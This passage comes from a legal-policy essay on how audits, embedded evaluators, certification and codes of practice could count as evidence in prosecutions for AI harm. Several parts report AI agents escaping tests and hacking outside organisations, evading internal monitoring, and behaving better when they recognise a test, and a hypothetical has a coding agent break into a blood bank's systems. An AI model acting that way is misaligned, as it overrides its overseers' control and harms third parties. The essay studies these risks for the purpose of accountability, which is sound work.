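- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

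The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part for a jury. An auditor who asked how OpenAI's teams passed warnings to each other might have found the poor communication that preceded the July 2026 intrusions, without knowing how the model worked.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe what it removed and why. Under the bill text, even the state's attorney general receives the redacted version. The developer has to keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so a prosecutor would know that it existed and could ask a court to order its disclosure.

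The audit provision does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether the developer's thresholds are low enough. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that promised to test its models "as appropriate" and did so twice a year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, suggests that developers hold a trial audit before the duty begins, to find and fix problems. A trial audit would be better evidence of care if the developer also asked the auditor to criticise the framework itself.

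Even an auditor with a wider remit would find safety claims hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science cannot yet support. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the test it promised, but there is not yet an accepted standard for judging whether a good score means that the model is safe.

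### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have voluntarily let outsiders examine them more closely than Illinois requires. In October 2026 Anthropic started giving METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their publications.

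Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety itself.

Access also lets evaluators see problems they would miss in a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, and an outsider who receives only the model cannot check, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it.

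METR's recent work shows how much the terms of a review matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), conducted under older terms, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had far more access and could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

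Those redactions hindered readers much more than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it thought that restoring the five redacted passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. In November, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not judge whether METR had chosen the right one. A jury would need to see that evidence, perhaps in a closed hearing, before giving METR's conclusion much weight.

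A jury would also need to read the reasoning behind an audit's overall conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also agreed with the February report that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It found the company's own evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

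An evaluator may agree that a model was safe but find that the company had poor grounds for thinking so. The company would quote the first finding to the jury, but the second is closer to what the jury has to decide, because the procedures defence concerns the care the company took, not whether its guess turned out to be right.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments differ:

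- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would be able to tell from the models' reasoning.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
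- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

The limits are tighter than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if one of those models later caused harm, the public report would contain nothing about it. But the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a prosecutor could use it to show what the committee knew.

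Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz quotes another restriction, under which Apollo Research can publish what it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions. Such a disclosure would be valuable at a trial because a jury could see what the evaluators had been unable to check.

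Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

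METR has published criticism of Anthropic's survey evidence, which is some reason to trust its judgement. But criticising a survey is easier than publishing a finding that could stop a major release, and METR depends on Anthropic for continued access. Commercial ties may create similar pressure. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what information the evaluators should see. A jury hearing from an evaluator should learn about the evaluator's financial and social ties to the defendant.

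### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Developers might seek certification mainly for legal protection. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Developers of certified models would have gained protection in civil lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not pass in 2025 and does not appear to have become law before California's two-year legislative session ended in August 2026. Although it covered only civil claims, a legislature could attach the same kind of protection to an AI harm offence.

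Supporters of this model reasonably argue that specialist certifiers could update their requirements faster than a legislature can, and that careful developers would know before an accident how a court was likely to treat them. But if developers can choose among several certifiers, they may prefer a lenient one. The state could withdraw its approval of a lenient certifier, but might discover the leniency only after somebody was hurt.

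The effect of certification would depend heavily on how the drafters worded the protection. If certification were a complete defence, a prosecutor who proved that the developer had ignored an obvious warning would still lose. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care until the prosecutor proved otherwise. Even this weaker protection would remove the reverse burden, because a certified developer would no longer have to prove its defence. The prosecutor would need the developer's internal records to show what the certifier had missed.

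The UK has not given certification that effect for bribery. The Ministry of Justice's guidance on the Bribery Act suggests that companies consider outside verification of their procedures, and mentions that some may be able to be certified against an anti-bribery standard. But it warns that certification "may not necessarily mean" that the procedures are adequate for all purposes under the offence. The Airbus case supports this warning, because staff there were evading a compliance programme whose design had been certified. The guidance's approach would suit AI better than SB 813's, at least until there is evidence that certified developers cause less harm.

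### The PIP breast implants

The scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, shows how a dangerous product can get through certification. European law required an approved outside body to check PIP's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested. In 2010 French regulators discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted having staff hide this from the inspectors, and a French court later sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

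Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that the certifier would have discovered PIP's fraud if it had checked the company's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. A certifier did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. The Paris Court of Appeal took a stricter view in 2021 and held TÜV Rheinland liable to victims for negligence.

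Those courts had to decide what a certifier owed to patients, not whether a certificate protects a manufacturer from conviction. PIP could hardly have relied on its certificate, because it had deceived the certifier. A harder case would be an honest manufacturer whose supplier had secretly changed the silicone. The certificate would then be evidence that the manufacturer had a sound system, but the court would still need to know whether anyone had tested the deliveries.

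AI auditors face a similar problem even when the developer is honest, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it does in ordinary use. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, so the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires unannounced inspections at least once every five years. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to let auditors choose a random sample of records of its ordinary use, without warning the staff who run the model.

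### How much a clean audit should count

The value of a clean audit depends on how likely the audit was to catch the fault that caused the harm. In the imaginary industry described earlier, only about one in eleven of the companies that had an incident had good procedures. If every company with an incident had passed an audit that catches 60% of companies with poor procedures and never fails a good one, the share with good procedures would rise to one in five. An audit that caught 90% would raise it to one in two.

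Even the stricter audit would not prove the company's defence by itself, because it would not show that the company's procedures were more likely than not to be good. Nobody has measured how many poor developers an AI audit would catch, and the calculation assumes that the auditor looked for the kind of fault that led to the incident. An audit of whether a company published its transparency reports on time should count for almost nothing if the incident was that its agents escaped from a test.

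A jury should weigh each of an auditor's findings by the access the auditor had to the evidence for it. If METR's staff had sampled a model's records themselves, a jury could give real weight to their finding that they saw no attempts to evade monitoring. The staff could not vouch in the same way for a claim they had read only in the company's own report. If the audit report is redacted, the jury may see only the evaluators' conclusion, even if the evaluators saw everything they needed. A judge could solve this by ordering the company to disclose the rest.

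A critical audit can help the defence more than a clean one if the company acted on the findings. In October 2026, after three weeks of testing, METR reported several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. If OpenAI closes those gaps and keeps a record of the repairs, it will have good evidence that its procedures work. The same report will show that the danger was foreseeable if OpenAI leaves a gap open and an agent uses it.

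Audits also go out of date. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared on 5 November, almost four months later, and an annual audit could be up to a year old when an incident happens. The jury should ask what changed after the auditor finished. A clean audit of an agent that could only read files is little help to a developer that later gave the agent internet access and working passwords, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

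## Approved codes of practice with special evidential status

Audits, standards and safety frameworks would all be ordinary evidence, and each side could argue about how much weight the jury should give them. A legislature can settle part of that argument in advance by defining the effect an official document has in court. British workplace safety law has done this since 1974 with approved codes of practice, which give employers practical guidance on meeting their legal duties. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says these codes have "a special status in law".

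### How the 1974 Act works

Section 16 of the Act lets HSE approve a code that it wrote itself, or all or part of a code that somebody else wrote. HSE must first consult the appropriate government departments and other bodies, and then get the consent of the Secretary of State, a government minister. Its written notice of approval must give the start date and list the legal duties that the code covers. HSE must consult and get consent again to revise a code or withdraw its approval.

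Section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* governs the use of a code at a criminal trial. Departing from a code is not an offence in itself, since another method may meet the employer's duty equally well. But if the employer failed to follow a provision relevant to something the prosecution must prove, the court must treat that matter as proved unless the employer satisfies the court that it met the duty in another way.

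*The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (Green and Moody, 2021) describes a case in which a care home resident died after being scalded by hot bath water, and prosecutors charged the company and its director. Suppose an approved code had called for care homes to fit valves that limit the temperature of bath water, and this home had none. The court would treat it as proved that residents were at risk, unless the home showed that it controlled the temperature in another way, such as a limit on the boiler.

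The home would then have a second defence under section 40 if it could prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had done all that was "reasonably practicable", the test in the Squibb asbestos case. According to *Proving the offence*, part of HSE's enforcement guide, an employer need not take a precaution if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

The care home company and its director challenged this reverse burden before their trial, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal refused them permission to appeal. The court considered itself bound by *R v Chargot* (2008), in which Lord Hope reasoned that an injury at work shows that the employer failed to ensure safety. His reasoning could help supporters of an AI harm offence, because they cannot argue, as the Law Commission did for fraud, that the prosecutor has already proved a crime. But it depends on the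 employer's existing duty to keep people safe, so a legislature that wanted to make the same argument about AI would first have to give developers a general duty to protect the public from their systems.

### Copying section 17 into an AI harm offence

Section 17 would lose most of its effect if a legislature copied it word for word into an AI harm offence. Its rule about breach applies only to matters that the prosecution must prove. Under Slabe's proposal, these are the harm, the AI system's part in causing it, and the company's role in developing and deploying the system. The company has to prove that its procedures were adequate. A code on testing and monitoring would be almost entirely about procedures, so proving a breach of it would rarely establish anything the prosecution had to prove.

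The wording of section 17 would also fit a failure-to-prevent offence badly. The section applies when a defendant is accused of contravening a "requirement or prohibition" in the law, but a failure-to-prevent offence contains no separate requirement to have good procedures. The company is guilty because the harm happened and its defence failed.

These difficulties are easy to overlook because HSE's summary of section 17 is broader than the section itself. According to the summary, a court will treat a breach of the code as proof that the employer broke the law, unless the employer had suitable alternative measures. A drafter relying on that summary might expect the same clause to defeat the procedures defence, but the actual wording would not.

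The copied rule might have some effect on record-keeping. Suppose the code told developers to log which of their agents took which actions, and a developer kept no logs. A prosecutor could argue that the missing logs were relevant to whether the developer's agent caused the harm, and that the court should therefore treat causation as proved. That would be a severe consequence for poor records, so a legislature that wanted it should say so clearly, though there would be some justification for it because only the developer could have kept the logs.

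The copied section would also make relevant parts of the code admissible in evidence, but prosecutors may gain little from that. HSE already advises them to use official or industry guidance to answer likely defence arguments before they close their case, because they may not get another chance. They could probably do the same with AI guidance that had no special legal status.

### Two clauses written for the procedures defence

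A drafter who wanted the code to have more effect would have to connect it directly to what the company must prove. The first of two possible clauses makes a company explain its departure from the code:

> The procedures defence fails if the prosecution proves that the company did not follow a provision of the approved code and that the provision was relevant to how the harm happened, unless the company proves that it had another measure in place that was at least as effective.

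The company already has to prove its defence, so this clause mainly changes what it must prove. Without the clause, a developer that skipped one important test could point to its many other precautions and ask the jury to find its procedures reasonable overall. The clause requires it to show what it did in place of that test. The experts would then have one fairly narrow question to answer, which should make the jury's task easier.

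Because a single unexplained breach can defeat the whole defence, the clause covers only provisions relevant to how the harm happened. This would normally exclude paperwork deadlines.

The second clause rewards a company that followed the code:

> If the company proves that it followed every provision of the approved code relevant to how the harm happened, the court must presume that its procedures were adequate unless the prosecution proves otherwise.

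This clause would help defendants a great deal, especially if the prosecution had to meet the usual criminal standard. Suppose the jury thinks there is a 70% chance that the procedures were inadequate. Without the presumption, the company would be convicted because it has not shown that its procedures were probably adequate. The presumption would lead to an acquittal because the jury is not sure that they were inadequate.

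A legislature could enact both clauses, but it would need more confidence in the code to enact the second. If the code leaves out a useful precaution, the first clause does no harm, because the company still has to prove the rest of its defence. Under the second clause, the omission could protect a careless company. The first clause is therefore safer for an untried code.

### A ladder of legal effects

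Legislatures can give a code more or less influence over the verdict. The UK's fraud guidance has the least, because it is only advisory. The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* (2024) is "not intended to provide a safe harbour". It says that courts will take adherence to its principles into account, but that only a court can decide whether procedures were reasonable. Industry bodies can write more detailed guidance for their own sectors, but the fraud legislation gives ministers no way to raise the status of that guidance. HSE, by contrast, could approve an industry's code and so bring it within section 17.

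An evidential code, such as one under section 17, is at the next level. A presumption of conformity, like the one EU law attaches to harmonised standards, is above it. A full safe harbour is at the top. Illinois's bill SB 3444 proposed something close to a full safe harbour for developers that publish certain safety documents.

The differences are easier to see in an example. Suppose an approved code requires developers to test, before any employee uses a new AI agent, whether it will try to enter outside systems. A developer's coding agent later breaks into a blood bank's stock system while looking for spare computing power and corrupts the records. Surgeons postpone operations, and a patient dies. The table compares a developer that skipped the test with one that carried it out properly and found no problem.

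| Legal effect of the code | If the developer skipped the test | If the developer carried out the test |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory guidance | The jury may count this against it but can still find its procedures reasonable overall | The test helps, but the developer must still prove its whole defence |
| Evidential code copied from section 17 | Much the same, though the code is certain to be admissible | Much the same |
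| Evidential code with the first clause above | The defence fails unless the developer proves it had an equally effective measure | The developer must still prove its whole defence |
| Presumption of adequacy, as in the second clause | There is no presumption, so the developer must prove its defence in the usual way | If it followed the other relevant provisions too, the prosecution must prove its procedures inadequate |
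| Full safe harbour | There is no protection, so the developer must prove its defence in the usual way | If it met the other conditions, it is not guilty, even if staff ignored a later warning |

Under the first clause, the developer that skipped the test might still have a good answer if it had run the agent only on computers with no outside connection, which would ordinarily have been safer than running the test and then giving the agent internet access. But this agent reached a blood bank, so the developer would have to explain how it got out. A claim that the agent seemed harmless in other work would not be enough, because the test was meant to find behaviour that ordinary work might not reveal.

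The developer that passed the test is a harder case. Suppose an engineer noticed a week later that the agent had begun scanning outside networks, and a manager decided to let it continue. The code did not cover warnings that arrived after testing. A full safe harbour would protect this developer from conviction, even though its manager could have prevented the death.

Under a presumption, the prosecutor could still use the warning to prove that the procedures were inadequate. Drafters of an AI statute could make this clear by adapting the Home Office's warning about unaddressed risks, so that a company loses the presumption if it knew of a serious danger outside the code and did nothing reasonable about it. This exception would be especially useful for AI because a code may not yet cover a new model's abilities.

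### The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the nearest thing to an official code for frontier developers. *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from the Maltese data protection regulator (IDPC), describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared with many interested groups. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of the most advanced ones.

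CSIS found that the safety chapter, like the state laws in California and New York, requires a safety framework, risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on their severity. Signatories promise to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

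The EU's rules also cover more kinds of harm than the state laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. CSIS notes that the EU also counts damage to infrastructure. The blood bank case would be far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk, but could plausibly fall within the EU's concerns.

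Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to AI for Less Suffering's copy of the Commission's list. Meta refused to sign. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta complained of legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the Act.

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, and that they will be trusted more because they are open about their methods. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter. According to the law firm Bristows, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, undertook that for the first year it would treat signatories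 that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

The Code has more influence than the UK's fraud guidance because a regulator has promised to organise its enforcement around it. It ranks below a presumption of conformity, however, because no court has to treat a signatory as compliant. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code is "adequate" for demonstrating compliance. A defendant might quote that word to a jury, but it describes the Code, not any signatory's precautions.

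The Code also works a little like section 17, because companies can comply by other means. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". A company such as Meta, which rejected the Code, may therefore have to explain its own methods by comparison with it. But there is no equivalent of section 17's rule that a breach can count as proof in court.

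### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

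The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 developers. They went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with it, according to a press report that Cornelißen cites. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic also faced formal scrutiny, although both had signed the Code and were talking to the regulator. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these powers by early December.

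OpenAI's record also shows why signing a code should not count as following it. Its agents escaped from a test in May and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required. A presumption of adequacy should therefore depend on proof that a company followed the relevant provisions.

These cases have also exposed a dispute about whether the Act covers models still being tested. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce risk run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Constantin reports that some lawyers disagree, arguing that an exemption for research excludes testing from the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market. *The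 EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that the Act may not cover some future incidents.

The blood bank case would raise the same dispute. If the developer had skipped the test before internal use, the AI Office could ask why, and the developer could reply that the agent was never on the market. In an English or Australian prosecution, the EU Code would at most be evidence of good practice. If the developer had signed the Code, the prosecutor could also argue that the developer had accepted that the risk needed managing.

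A regulator outside the EU could still use the Code if it had HSE's power to approve part of somebody else's document. It could approve the safety chapter without the copyright chapter and add more specific rules. For example, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that developers might have to restrict a model's internet access until they had dealt with a safety problem. The regulator should also state that the rules apply to internal use, so that a developer could not avoid them by arguing that its agent was not yet on sale.

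## Scaling the required procedures to developer size and model capability

Requiring the same precautions of every developer would demand too much of some and too little of others. The UK's fraud guidance avoids this by letting procedures vary with both the risk and the size of the business. Fraud risk usually rises with size, since a bigger company has more staff, handles more money and offers more opportunities to cheat. With AI, even a small business can pose a high risk, because a small team can download a model that cost another company a fortune to train. Drafters of an AI harm offence would therefore have to decide how far adequate procedures should depend on a developer's resources and how far on its model's capabilities.

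### Where existing laws draw the line

The UK offence of failing to prevent fraud covers only companies that exceed at least two of three size limits: 250 employees, £36 million in turnover and £18 million in assets. If Parliament used the same test in an AI harm offence, smaller developers would be exempt however dangerous their models were. The offence of failing to prevent bribery has no size threshold, so a jury was able to convict Skansen, a small contractor.

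California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The heavier duties, including the duty to publish a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding these duties by training its models through a small subsidiary.

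Under California's law, a developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has to disclose very little about its model's dangers. The text in AGORA requires it to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Only a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

The EU sets its computing threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which its developer must then assess and reduce. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate a model below the threshold, so a developer can't be sure of escaping the stricter rules by using less computing power.

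The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with three tiers, has the most elaborate scale. In the July text, the financial tests cover a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, and each tier includes the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
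| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

Counting spending improves on the state laws. A start-up that has spent $2 billion of its investors' money on AI but earned only $100 million would count as large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. The federal bill also requires more of the smallest frontier developers, because their reports must cover risk assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

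The bill has not passed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of the July version, has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revision as the least prescriptive of three serious federal bills on frontier AI.

The top-tier verifier would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The July bill would apply this test only to the richest developers, although a small company's model could fail it as easily as a large company's.

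### Three companies under the same rules

The companies below are imaginary, and the costs are rough assumptions rather than published estimates. All three supply their models in the United States and Europe.

The giant lab has annual revenue of $40 billion, has spent $60 billion on AI over three years and trained its newest model with 5 × 10²⁷ operations. The small lab has 60 employees, annual revenue of $20 million (about £15 million) and $200 million (about £150 million) in the bank. Using efficient methods and only 6 × 10²⁵ operations, it trained a model that hacks as well as the giant's previous one. The modifier has eight employees and annual revenue of $2 million. It downloaded a model that another company had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then used 10²² more operations to make it better at finding security weaknesses and less likely to refuse requests.

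| Rule | Giant lab | Small lab | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK fraud size test | Covered | Exempt: it meets only the assets condition | Exempt |
| State frontier laws | Covered as a large developer | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Covered | Covered | Probably exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Covered in the top tier | Exempt | Unclear; the lowest tier at most |

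The giant lab should have the full range of precautions: teams that test each model before staff use it, sealed environments for dangerous tests, outside testers, and people on duty at all hours who can stop an agent. If 600 specialists cost $500,000 each a year, and computing and outside work cost another $100 million, the total is $400 million a year, or 1% of revenue. At that level of spending, the lab would struggle to convince a jury that it couldn't afford to monitor one more group of evaluations.

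The small lab faces much the same danger with far less money. It needs about five people to keep one on duty around the clock, since a week has 168 hours. At $400,000 each, they cost $2 million a year, which is 10% of the small lab's revenue, compared with 0.005% of the giant's. Adding $2 million for five engineers to test and contain the model, $1 million for outside testers and $1 million for computing would bring the cost of precautions to 30% of the small lab's revenue.

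The same $6 million is only 3% of the small lab's cash. Young AI companies often live on investment for years, so a jury that looked only at revenue would underestimate what they could afford. The small lab could also save money by running its model only on isolated computers and selling access to a few vetted customers, because it would then need fewer people to watch the model. A legislature should accept a cheaper method like this if it controls the danger equally well.

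Under American law, as written or as proposed in July, the small lab would have no frontier duties because its training run was too small. The federal bill's emergency power to suspend a model would not apply either, since it covers only frontier models. Among these jurisdictions, only the EU has rules that would treat the small lab's model as a serious risk.

### The firm that modifies someone else's model

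The modifier is harder to classify because the answer depends on whose computing power counts. California counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model), so the modified version is still a frontier model. But the state defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the modifier used 1/20,000 as much as the original developer. The July federal text omits those words, so a regulator might argue that the modifier, eight people with a small fine-tuning budget, had become a frontier developer.

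Legislators have tried setting a separate threshold for modifications. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California Assembly analysis. The modifier used 3,000 times less compute than that. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a firm as the provider of a modified model if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute. The modifier also used far less than that.

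These thresholds exempt thousands of firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, such as answering questions about insurance. They also exempt the change most likely to matter to a court, which is removing a model's refusals. This can make a model much more dangerous without making it any more capable, and it takes too little computing power to reach the thresholds.

An AI harm offence should therefore judge the modifier on what its change did. Adequate procedures might mean reading the original developer's safety report, testing the model before and after the change, checking who the customers are and keeping logs. Six weeks of work by two engineers, plus a $50,000 outside test, would cost about $140,000, or 7% of the modifier's revenue. If the tests showed that the new version would help anyone break into a hospital, the modifier would have to restore the refusals or restrict access.

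The original developer should have to answer for its decision to publish a model's weights. It can't recall them or monitor what people do with their copies, so it should expect some users to remove the safeguards and should test the model without them before release. The July federal bill moves in this direction by giving the release of weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. A developer that tested only the version with its refusals intact would have a weak defence if a copy without them caused harm.

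Slabe's wording would need attention where one company modifies another's model. The modifier arguably developed and deployed its own version, but the original developer could reply that it never developed or deployed the version that caused the harm. Drafters could make each company responsible for the danger its own decisions added, so that neither could avoid trial by blaming the other.

### Why computing power is a weakening guide

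Legislators have good practical reasons to use training compute. Nobody can measure in advance how well an unfinished model will hack, but a developer can estimate compute before training starts and an outsider can often check it. California requires its Department of Technology to consider qualities like these when it recommends changes to the definitions, which it must do every year from January 2027.

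But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2026 would need only 10²⁵ by about April 2028. Their estimate ranges from five to 14 months per halving, so the same tenfold fall could take between about a year and a half and four years. Their data also end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so today's pace may be different.

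The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This does not mean that training a model has become 13 times cheaper, but a small firm with a modest budget can now get results that only a rich company could have afforded a year or two earlier. The legal thresholds are based on the computing power used in training, not on what a company spends on running an agent, even though an agent with more time to work can often do more.

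The July federal bill handles this badly. It requires the official in charge to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in efficiency, but it only allows the official to raise the thresholds. As efficiency improves, dangerous models need less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold.

Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, since it can bring smaller companies under the law. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the threshold eventually to cover much smaller start-ups.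 His objection is fair if a law imposes every duty at the threshold, but much weaker if crossing it only obliges a company to test its model and find out whether it needs to do more.

### Whether small firms deserve leniency

California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the federal bill, similarly argued that the law should not regulate every AI developer the same way, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Many precautions cost the same whatever a company's size, so identical rules would hurt small companies most and could leave a few large ones without competitors. Outside audits may be especially expensive, because Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify under the Illinois law at first.

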